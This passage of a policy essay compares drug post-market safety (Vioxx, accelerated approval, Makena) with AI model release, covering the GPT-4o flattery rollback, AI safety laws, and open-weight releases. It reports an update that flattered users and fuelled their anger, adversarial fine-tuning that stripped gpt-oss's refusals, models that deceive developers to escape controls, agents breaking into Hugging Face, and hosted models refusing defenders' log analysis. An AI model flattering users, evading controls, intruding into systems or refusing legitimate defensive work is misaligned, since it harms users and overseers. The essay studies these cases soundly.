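extra cases = users × extra risk per user per year × years on the market

The years on the market are the time needed to detect the harm, decide what to do and withdraw the product. In APPROVe, Vioxx caused 0.72 extra clotting events per 100 patient-years (1.50 − 0.78). If two million people take such a drug, the extra cases come to

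2,000,000 × 0.0072 = 14,400 a year

or about 40 a day. The table applies this rate to the history of Vioxx. It is an illustration and not an estimate of the actual harm, because it assumes that two million people took the drug throughout and that they had the same risk as the trial's patients.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken | Extra events in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the harm | May 1999 to March 2000, when VIGOR ended | 10 months | 12,000 |
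| Deciding what to do | March 2000 to September 2004 | 4.5 years | 65,000 |
| Withdrawing the drug | 27 to 30 September 2004 | 3 days | 120 |

The confidence interval for the difference in rates is wide, so the yearly figure could be as low as 3,800 or as high as 25,000. Whatever the figure, more than four-fifths of the harm in this example happens after the first strong warning, when faster detection could no longer help.

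Some of that time was necessary, because VIGOR alone did not prove that Vioxx was dangerous. But Merck and the FDA could have restricted the drug without withdrawing it while they waited for better evidence. Graham thought the agency should have banned the high dose. Richard Bergström, who led the European drug industry's association, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that companies usually restrict a drug in steps before withdrawing it. Each step would have reduced the number of users or their risk while a trial was under way.

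### Merck's defence and its incentives

Merck maintains it acted responsibly. It had tested Vioxx in about 10,000 patients before approval, says it monitored the drug carefully, and withdrew it voluntarily. Much of the other evidence before 2004 was reassuring. A combined analysis of 23 trials, with more than 28,000 patients, found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. Jenkins and Seligman note that two long placebo-controlled trials in patients with early Alzheimer's disease found no significant difference either.

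Regulators with access to the data also hesitated. Lourdes Villalba, the FDA's medical officer for Vioxx, described the results as conflicting and said, "We were not asleep at the wheel," according to the Sun Journal. In November 2003 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits of Vioxx and similar drugs outweighed their risks. Merck stopped sales within days once a placebo-controlled trial showed clear harm.

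Some experts think Merck should not have withdrawn Vioxx even then. Krumholz would have kept it on sale and released all the data so that patients could decide whether the relief was worth the risk. Merck's strongest defence is that the drug worked well and protected some people from ulcers. Its defence of what it told people is weaker, because patients could not weigh a risk that the published paper had understated and that Merck attributed to the benefits of another drug.

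Merck had a strong reason to prefer the explanation that naproxen was protective, because it could then continue to sell Vioxx, one of its best-selling products. Withdrawing the drug would have ended those sales immediately, whereas the harm from waiting fell mainly on patients. Merck would pay for that harm only later, and only if somebody showed that the drug was responsible.

Lawsuits reduce this incentive, but not by much when the harm is common even without the drug. With a relative risk of 1.92, Vioxx caused about 48% of the clotting events among its users. For any one patient, something else was slightly more likely to be the cause, which makes an individual claim hard to prove. Even so, by 2014 Vioxx had reportedly cost Merck nearly $6 billion in litigation, compared with about $11 billion in revenue from the drug.

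This incentive can affect the judgement of even an honest company. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* draws on Merck's internal documents to argue that self-regulation can break down when large profits are at stake. Krumholz, who also read internal emails, saw nobody trying to harm patients. "People believed in the drug," he said. Such belief may be harder to correct than deceit, because employees who share it will find the reassuring explanation obvious.

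Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the 2004 hearing, objected that the FDA office that monitored drugs on the market answered to the office that had approved them. Officials who recommended withdrawing a drug might therefore have to persuade colleagues that approving it had been wrong.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version praised users excessively and agreed with them too readily. In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

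OpenAI thought that changes in training had caused the model's flattery. One change was to reward the model partly for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to be agreed with. The company believed that this had weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model had done well in the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch evaluations did not include a test for flattery, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against these favourable results. It relied on the results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

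Users began sharing examples of the flattery soon after the release. OpenAI had recognised the problem by 27 April, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It said it would hold back a model over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if it could not measure them precisely and users seemed to like the model. It also planned to test for flattery and to let volunteers try some updates early. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 fits this policy but does not fully test it, because that model had done measurably worse in evaluations.

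### How the two cases compare

Both companies judged a warning about their own product, and both had measured its benefits better than its harms. Merck had designed VIGOR to measure stomach problems, and OpenAI had measured whether users liked the update. OpenAI's measure was more misleading because flattery can raise a model's ratings. The update's fault therefore made it look successful, whereas clots did not make patients like Vioxx more.

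The harm from ChatGPT was much easier to see than the harm from Vioxx. A user could recognise flattery in a single answer and compare it with what the model had written a week earlier, but nobody could tell from one heart attack whether Vioxx had caused it.

OpenAI also had much less to lose by reversing the GPT-4o update than Merck had by withdrawing Vioxx. OpenAI could restore the earlier version, keep serving its customers, and admit the mistake with little loss, while Merck had no safer version of Vioxx to offer. The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence that a developer can act quickly on an obvious fault when it has little to lose, but weak evidence of how the same company would respond to an uncertain warning about a product that earned most of its revenue. The signs of distress among ChatGPT users are more like the Vioxx problem, because distress is also common among people who don't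 use ChatGPT and OpenAI has no comparison group.

Even a quick rollback can come after heavy use. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If all of them had the update for four days, their combined exposure was about 5.5 million person-years. Two million people taking Vioxx for as long as it was on the market would have had about 10.7 million. The comparison is crude, since many people use ChatGPT only briefly each week and a flattering answer is usually far less dangerous than a blood clot. Still, a developer with so many users cannot rely on speed alone to keep harm small.

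One way to limit a seller's bias is to give outsiders the data and agree in advance which results will lead to a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal. APPROVe had part of this arrangement, since an outside board reviewed the safety data and recommended stopping the trial, but the board had no formal rule for when to do so. VIGOR also had a safety committee, but Merck paid its members. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist who served on it, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the committee probably lacked some of the information it needed. He has not joined an industry-funded safety committee since.

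## Whether studies promised for after release are carried out

The trial that ended sales of Vioxx took place because Merck wanted to sell the drug for another purpose. A regulator that approves a drug on early evidence cannot count on the company happening to run such a trial, so it makes the company promise a further study. This protects patients only if the company finishes the study and the regulator acts on the result. The United States has used this arrangement since 1992 under accelerated approval, the closest real test of accepting later evidence in place of earlier evidence.

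### Requirements, commitments and penalties

A phase IV study may be a requirement, which a law or regulation obliges the company to carry out, or a commitment, which the company agrees to in writing although no law demands it. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, the agency can require a study to investigate a serious risk, to test a drug in children, or to confirm the benefit of a drug that received accelerated approval. It can also require one for a drug that it approved on animal data because trials of effectiveness in people would have been unethical or impossible. Companies can run this last kind of study only in an emergency, so some may never start.

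A 2007 law gave the FDA the power to require studies of serious risks. Before then, it could usually only ask for them. A company that falls behind its original timetable without good cause now breaks the law. The FDA can fine it $250,000 for a violation and up to $10 million if the violation continues, and the law also forbids the company to keep selling the drug.

The fines are small compared with the sales of a successful drug. A drug that earns $300 million a year takes in $10 million in about 12 days. A ban on sales would hurt the company far more, but it would also take the drug away from patients who rely on it, so the FDA has good reason not to impose one over a late study. The agency's report describes these powers but gives no example of their use.

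Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, as RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, notes. An early start helps because patients have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once any doctor can prescribe the drug. Companies must also report on the trial's progress about every 180 days, and failing to pursue it diligently is now an offence. A company that contests a withdrawal gets a meeting and a written appeal instead of a formal hearing. An FDA spokesperson said these changes let the agency withdraw approvals more quickly, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

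### How many studies are late

The FDA's latest annual figures describe the position on 30 September 2024.

| Reason for the study | Open studies | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risk | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Use in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| Approval on animal data | 18 | 0 |
| All requirements | 1,636 | 489 (30%) |
| Voluntary commitments | 386 | 79 (20%) |

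A study that has not begun counts as on schedule until its start date passes. Of the 1,147 required studies on schedule, 616 had not started. But the FDA usually counts a study as late if it has missed its original timetable, even after agreeing that the company needs more time.

Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in its 2018 financial year, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) by September 2024. Another 75 were late, and the FDA had released companies from 64, for example because the study was no longer feasible or the drug had left the market. The remaining 65 had not yet started, were still running or were awaiting the FDA's review.

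Companies fulfilled 69 out of 100 of the studies they had volunteered for that year, a much better record than for the studies they were required to do. This gap does not mean that legal force is useless, because companies can choose to promise easy studies, while the required ones include trials in children, which often cannot start until researchers have more safety data from adults.

The studies of serious risks are the best guide to what might happen if AI developers promised safety studies after release, because the studies required under accelerated approval mainly test whether a drug works. A quarter of the serious-risk studies were late. Companies also failed to send the FDA 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due in the 2024 financial year.

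### Drugs approved before their benefit was confirmed

The inspector general of the US health department reviewed accelerated approval in 2022, after the FDA's disputed approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that the FDA's main drug centre had approved 278 applications this way by the end of 2021, and that 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of the 104 were recent, but 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

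Some delays had understandable causes. BioPharma Dive lists changes in the standard treatment and in the drug's ownership among the main ones. If a better treatment appears during a trial, doctors may no longer be willing to give the comparison group the old one.

Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023, *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*) found that companies had missed the FDA's deadline for more than half of the confirmatory trials for drugs approved from 2012 to 2021. HCPLive reports that 46% of trials for cancer drugs were late, compared with 93% for other drugs, though only about 16 trials were for other drugs. The overall share is much higher than the 17% in the FDA's table, mainly because the table covers only open studies and so leaves out trials that finished late.

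Companies also have a financial reason not to hurry these trials. Insurers pay full price for the drugs before anyone has confirmed that they work (AJMC, 2025). The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials. Completing a trial may add few sales if the drug works, and could end all sales of the drug if it does not.

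A finished trial may still not show whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for a median of 6.3 years. The FDA had given 29 of them (63%) regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still awaiting a decision. Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or better, so the FDA must have given at least nine uses regular approval without such evidence.

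The researchers also examined all 48 conversions to regular approval between 2013 and 2023. The FDA based 19 on longer survival and 21 on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died. It based seven on how many patients had tumours that shrank, sometimes along with how long the effect lasted, and granted one after a negative confirmatory trial. Accelerated approval already relies on early evidence such as tumour shrinkage, so the later studies behind those seven conversions did little to settle whether patients benefited. Edward Cliff, the senior author, warned that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it grants regular approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug, according to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024).

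Some of the drugs outside the 43% may still work, because seven trials were unfinished and larger or longer trials might have found a benefit. The record also improved in one respect, as the time taken to withdraw a drug fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period.

### Makena

The study promised for Makena, an injected hormone for preventing premature birth, contradicted the evidence behind its approval. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in February 2011, based mainly on one trial of 463 women who had already had a premature baby. About 37% of the women given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a sign that babies would probably be healthier, and required a larger trial to check.

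The first trial's designers had expected about 37% of women to give birth early without treatment. The women on Makena gave birth early at about that rate, so the drug's apparent benefit came largely from an unusually high rate in the placebo group. The women in the trial may have been at especially high risk, in which case the drug had helped them, or the high placebo rate may have been due to chance.

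The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and took nine years. Recruiting was hard in the United States, where the drug was already on sale, and most participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The results, announced in March 2019, showed no benefit. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and serious problems were about equally common among the babies in the two groups.

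Makena then stayed on sale for four more years. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw it. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, but the company asked for a formal hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. The company argued that the new trial had included too few women like those at high risk in the United States. The FDA found no convincing benefit among the American participants either, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The company offered to withdraw Makena gradually, but the FDA ended its approval in April 2023, effective immediately.

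The company reasonably pointed to differences between the two groups of women, and doctors had no other approved drug. But uncertainty kept Makena on the market when it arguably should have counted against the drug, because the FDA had approved it on the condition that a second trial would confirm the first, and the second trial did not. The 2022 law addresses much of the delay after 2019, but a faster withdrawal would not have produced the trial's results before 2019.

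HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 drugs and also found that the FDA had approved 3 of them despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. Two of the three have since left the market. A promise of later evidence can make it easier to overrule people who think the existing evidence is too weak.

### What patients gained from early access

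The best argument for accelerated approval is that some patients would have died waiting. The FDA created the programme during the AIDS epidemic, and it also gave patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia faster access to imatinib, which greatly improved their outlook. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 uses of drugs for conditions other than cancer, approved from 1992 to 2018. Three-quarters later received regular approval, and the programme made drugs available about 4.5 years sooner. No company withdrew an approved use for safety reasons, although the FDA often added boxed warnings about serious risks that emerged later.

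Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gain directly in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. They combined trial results with records of how many people on Medicare, which mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, took cancer drugs before the drugs received regular approval or were withdrawn. About 179,000 people had early access to drugs for 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020. Together they gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each.

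Few patients gained the average amount, because three uses, two in lung cancer and one in melanoma, supplied 68% of the extra years of life. About 45% of patients took a drug for a use that was eventually shown to extend life, and 17% took one for a use later withdrawn, a share that had risen to 26% by 2020. In four cases the drug appeared to shorten lives. The estimate may miss some benefits, because the researchers assumed no gain where trials had no survival data.

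Speeding up confirmatory trials would preserve much of the benefit of early access while exposing fewer people to drugs that do not work. These trials already tend to finish sooner for drugs that work well. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports a median of 2.3 years to complete confirmatory trials that showed a large benefit, against 3.9 years for the others. In breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that drug uses with no survival benefit stayed in the early-access period for an average of 36 months, more than twice as long as uses with a survival benefit.

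The drugs that help patients least are available the longest without confirmation of their benefit. Companies may delay trials when they expect bad results, but a large benefit also takes less time to detect. In an analysis by Naci and colleagues, capping early access at 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, reduced the extra cost to Medicare for each year of life gained from about $263,000 to $179,000.

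### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on when a confirmatory trial counts as under way. The company would generally need to have begun enrolling patients and to have a realistic completion date, which would make accelerated approval stricter.

Other changes reduce the evidence needed before approval. In September 2025 the FDA said it could approve treatments for some very rare genetic diseases after a single trial, even one without a control group, if other evidence supported the result. In November Prasad and Makary proposed a route for therapies tailored to individual patients, such as gene editing for a mutation that only a few people have. A company could win approval after treating several patients successfully, and would then collect data on whether the benefit lasted and whether unexpected harms appeared. The FDA turned this proposal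 into draft guidance in February 2026. That month the two officials also announced that one pivotal trial would be the default for drugs in general.

Draft guidance does not bind the FDA or companies, and the one-trial default rests on a 1997 law that already allowed such approvals. The FDA has not matched these changes with an equally firm demand for later evidence. A company whose drug gets regular approval after one trial does not automatically have to run a second. The FDA can require a study for reasons that include serious risks and accelerated approval, but it is not clear that it can require one just to check that an approved drug works. For many drugs, it may have to rely on voluntary commitments or on data that doctors and insurers happen to collect.

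Approving a drug on the promise of later studies may still be worthwhile for patients with a rare fatal disease, because a large trial could be impossible and patients would die waiting. The case is weaker for common diseases, where a company could run a second trial before approval and would have a much stronger reason to finish it than it would afterward.

### What AI developers owe after release

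AI developers do not need a regulator's approval to release a general-purpose model in the EU or the United States, so they cannot promise studies in exchange for approval. But they now have, or have promised to take on, some duties after release.

| Scheme | Main duties | Deadlines | Who checks | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Monitor risks, update the model's safety report, report serious incidents | Updates normally every 6 months; first incident report within 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
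| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents and assessments of risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; assessments normally every 3 months | The state's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, an internal safety team, outside audits and board oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | No legal penalty |

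The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

A developer that follows the code gives the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must then keep checking whether that judgement holds, for instance by collecting feedback from users and giving independent evaluators free access to the model. It must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a major security breach within 5, a death within 10 and serious damage to someone's health within 15. After that, it must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem.

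Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that maximum is far higher than the FDA's $10 million. But the developer designs most of the monitoring itself, and the time limits for reporting start only when it learns that its model may have been involved in an incident, so a company that monitors less carefully will have less to report.

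California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would almost certainly not have qualified, although millions of people used it.

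New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's, but Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They see the California law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Incident reports can provide some of that evidence, but like voluntary reports of drug side effects, they do not show how often harm occurs, and nobody has to run a study to find out.

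### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An internal team and an outside auditor are to check that these controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the board.

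Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, though, Congress might eventually turn the agreement's measures into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

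The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check, and they write those standards themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Avani Desai, whose company sells this kind of assessment, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her company could gain from stricter rules, but her question is fair because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

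An audit could still be useful, for instance by revealing that a company's monitors miss most dangerous behaviour. But an audit of controls tests whether a company's safeguards work as intended. Even a good result would not show whether heavy use of a chatbot makes depression worse, which is the kind of effect on people that a phase IV study examines.

### Making continued release depend on a study

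None of the three AI schemes makes a model's continued release depend on a completed study. The EU's comes closest, because a developer that finds a risk has become unacceptable is supposed to restrict or withdraw the model, and the Commission can force it to. But the model stays available until someone finds that the risk is unacceptable, and the developer has no deadline for answering any particular question about the model.

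Accelerated approval does specify the question to be studied and set a deadline, but an American drug also stays on sale by default when its trial is late. In Europe, a medicine approved on incomplete evidence receives a conditional authorisation that expires after one year unless it is renewed. To renew it, the company must apply and show how the required studies are progressing. Regulators often grant the renewal, but the company has to justify keeping the medicine on sale every year, rather than the regulator having to justify withdrawing it.

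A developer could similarly release a new version of a hosted model for six months, state which question its tests had left unresolved, and return users to the previous version unless an agreed study resolved it by then. Returning users to an older model would usually cost the company little, as with the GPT-4o rollback. Staged release already makes wider access depend on earlier results, as adaptive licensing does for drugs, but it does not normally make existing access expire. Someone other than the developer would also need to judge the study. Otherwise, the company could renew its own permission whenever the results were unclear.

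## When the release or the harm cannot be undone

A permission that expires is useful only if the developer can still end people's access to the model, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. Even a company that can withdraw its product may be unable to repair the damage. Either the release or the harm can be irreversible without the other. Merck stopped selling Vioxx within days, but some patients had already died. A developer can never recall a downloadable model, but it has no need to if the model is harmless.

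### What remains after a withdrawal

When a company withdraws a drug, it stops shipments, pharmacies return their stock, and patients finish or throw away the tablets they have. Each tablet can be taken only once, and although the formula stays public in patents and journals, making more tablets takes a factory.

The developer of a hosted model has faster and finer control. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of response: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company discovers that people are using its model for political sabotage and industrial espionage. The company limits the number of requests per hour but exempts emergency services and other critical customers it has approved in advance.

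Customers may also come to depend on a model, which makes it harder to remove. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

Switching off a hosted model does not remove what people have already copied from it. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model keeps working after the original is switched off. Distillation copies some abilities better than others, and a hosted model that refuses dangerous requests may pass on less of its dangerous knowledge. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models, though a lack of suitable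 training data could also explain the gap. Thieves could also steal a hosted model's weights, and the developer would then have no more control over their copy than if it had published the weights.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer can take down its own download page and publish a corrected version, but anyone with a copy of the old version can keep it and share it. They can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues say the restrictions they propose are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

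### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the models to cause harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI had long argued for correcting models after release, but because it could not correct these, it had to look for the worst misuse beforehand.

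OpenAI would have learned little from testing only the version it planned to publish, because attackers would modify it. Its researchers therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attackers would be a skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

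The researchers first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The researchers then trained one version in biology, using a web browser and laboratory instructions to which another AI model had added errors, and another version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

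They compared both versions with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level just under "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

- **Biology:** On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It still found fewer errors in laboratory instructions than human experts did. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival.
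- **Hacking:** Extra training barely helped, and the model stayed below o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

These results are much better evidence about an open-weight release than tests of how often the original model refuses. The comparison with rivals was also cautious, because the researchers did not retrain the rival models and probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. But they may have underestimated gpt-oss too, because they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools. Attackers can also keep the weights until better methods exist. If somebody finds a way to make an old hosted model more dangerous, its developer can test it again and restrict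 it. OpenAI can test gpt-oss again, but it can't restrict the weights it has already released.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine of them and at least partly addressed the six most urgent. The review was narrow, since OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in biology in advance but would not say what they were, so outsiders can see the model's scores but cannot compare them with the thresholds.

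### Later open-weight releases

Governments have since tested several open-weight models, but not always in time to influence a release. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its tests on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released in February. Defenders learned what to expect, but by then the weights had been public for three weeks.

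Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, as scheduled. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test that the British and American institutes ran before the weights were published. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking so far, and its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. The test came early enough to inform a decision on whether to release the weights, but the institutes had no power to hold back a Chinese company's model.

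Moonshot tried to make the weights themselves less dangerous in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot measured the effect by testing whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks, with three attempts at each. A version trained without the precaution succeeded in 90.5% of tasks, and the version meant for publication in 81.0%.

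The precaution doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that succeeds four times out of five is still a capable attacker. Anyone who buys computing power could also train it on hacking data again, and Moonshot's two figures do not show how much of its lost ability that would restore. Similarly, OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's early training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model without this reduction.

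According to Maier, Moonshot's rule is not to publish the weights of any model that is better at hacking than every existing model. The company says K3.1 Pro trailed proprietary models released at least three months earlier. The rule sets no fixed limit on hacking ability, so once hosted models at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, such as GPT-6 Astra, have been available for three months, it would seem to let Moonshot publish the weights of an equally capable model. A downloaded copy would lack the hosted models' monitoring and safeguards.

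Wallace and colleagues saw the same problem in judging a release only by how much it adds to existing open models. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more capable than the best one already available, no single release adds much, but 15 of them would more than double the capability that anyone can download. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on what it will publish.

### Whether withholding achieves anything

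Opponents of withholding say that if one company keeps its weights private, another will soon publish something similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short hacking tasks. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind comparable hosted ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. If this gap held for GPT-6 Astra, people could first download a model with similar hacking abilities between January and April 2027. That projection is rough, because AISI had few results on long attacks. But it suggests that keeping a model hosted lets its developer control access to those abilities for only a few months. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare.

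Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, presents a mathematical model of who has to wait. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Defenders work in many organisations that often lack these options. While a developer withholds its weights, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, *λ* per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), so publishing the weights at the start adds an expected

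*q* × e^(−*λt*)

to its capability at that point, where *q* is how useful the model is to the group.

Commey's example sets *λ* at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, the chance of still having no substitute is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps defenders more. But opportunistic criminals, who would hardly ever find a substitute, gain almost the full value of *q*.

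Commey then compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms. The table gives each policy's result in the main example, in arbitrary units, and the share of 2,048 other combinations of assumptions in which it did best.

| Policy | Result in the main example | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
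| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards on open weights are worthwhile here because they deter casual misuse, even though experts can remove them. Restricted access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

Commey chose the inputs as illustrations, so the shares are not probabilities. Restricted access was best in 32.3% of combinations when the inputs could vary over a wider range, and in 7.7% when they could vary over a narrower one. The model is more useful for showing what a developer must find out before claiming that withholding gains time, especially how quickly attackers could get a substitute.

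Commey's model cannot settle whether irreversibility should rule out publishing weights. It represents the inability to recall them as a single penalty, set at 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. If that penalty were above about 0.73, restricted access would be better than publishing those weights immediately. Someone who fears a catastrophe would choose a far higher figure than 0.38, and nothing in the model shows that they would be wrong.

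A head start also has to be long enough for defenders to use it. If defenders need about five months on average to deploy protection, and attackers find substitutes at the rate in Commey's example, a three-month head start gives a defender only about a 42% chance of deploying protection before attackers get an equivalent model.

There is some direct evidence that open weights help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. Commey recounts that hosted models refused, apparently because the records contained real attack code. Hugging Face completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private.

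But GLM-5.2 could be useful to attackers for the same reasons it was useful to Hugging Face. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks. Defenders could also get help in an emergency without anyone publishing weights. Commey suggests that providers of hosted models could offer verified responders a mode with fewer refusals, or that organisations could keep an approved model on their own systems without making it public. Either would take preparation, and small organisations might not qualify.

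### Why irreversible deaths do not rule out monitoring drugs

Death is irreversible, yet regulators accept that some approved drugs will kill people and rely on monitoring to limit the deaths. If they required proof of safety before release whenever a drug might cause irreversible harm, hardly any drug could go on sale.

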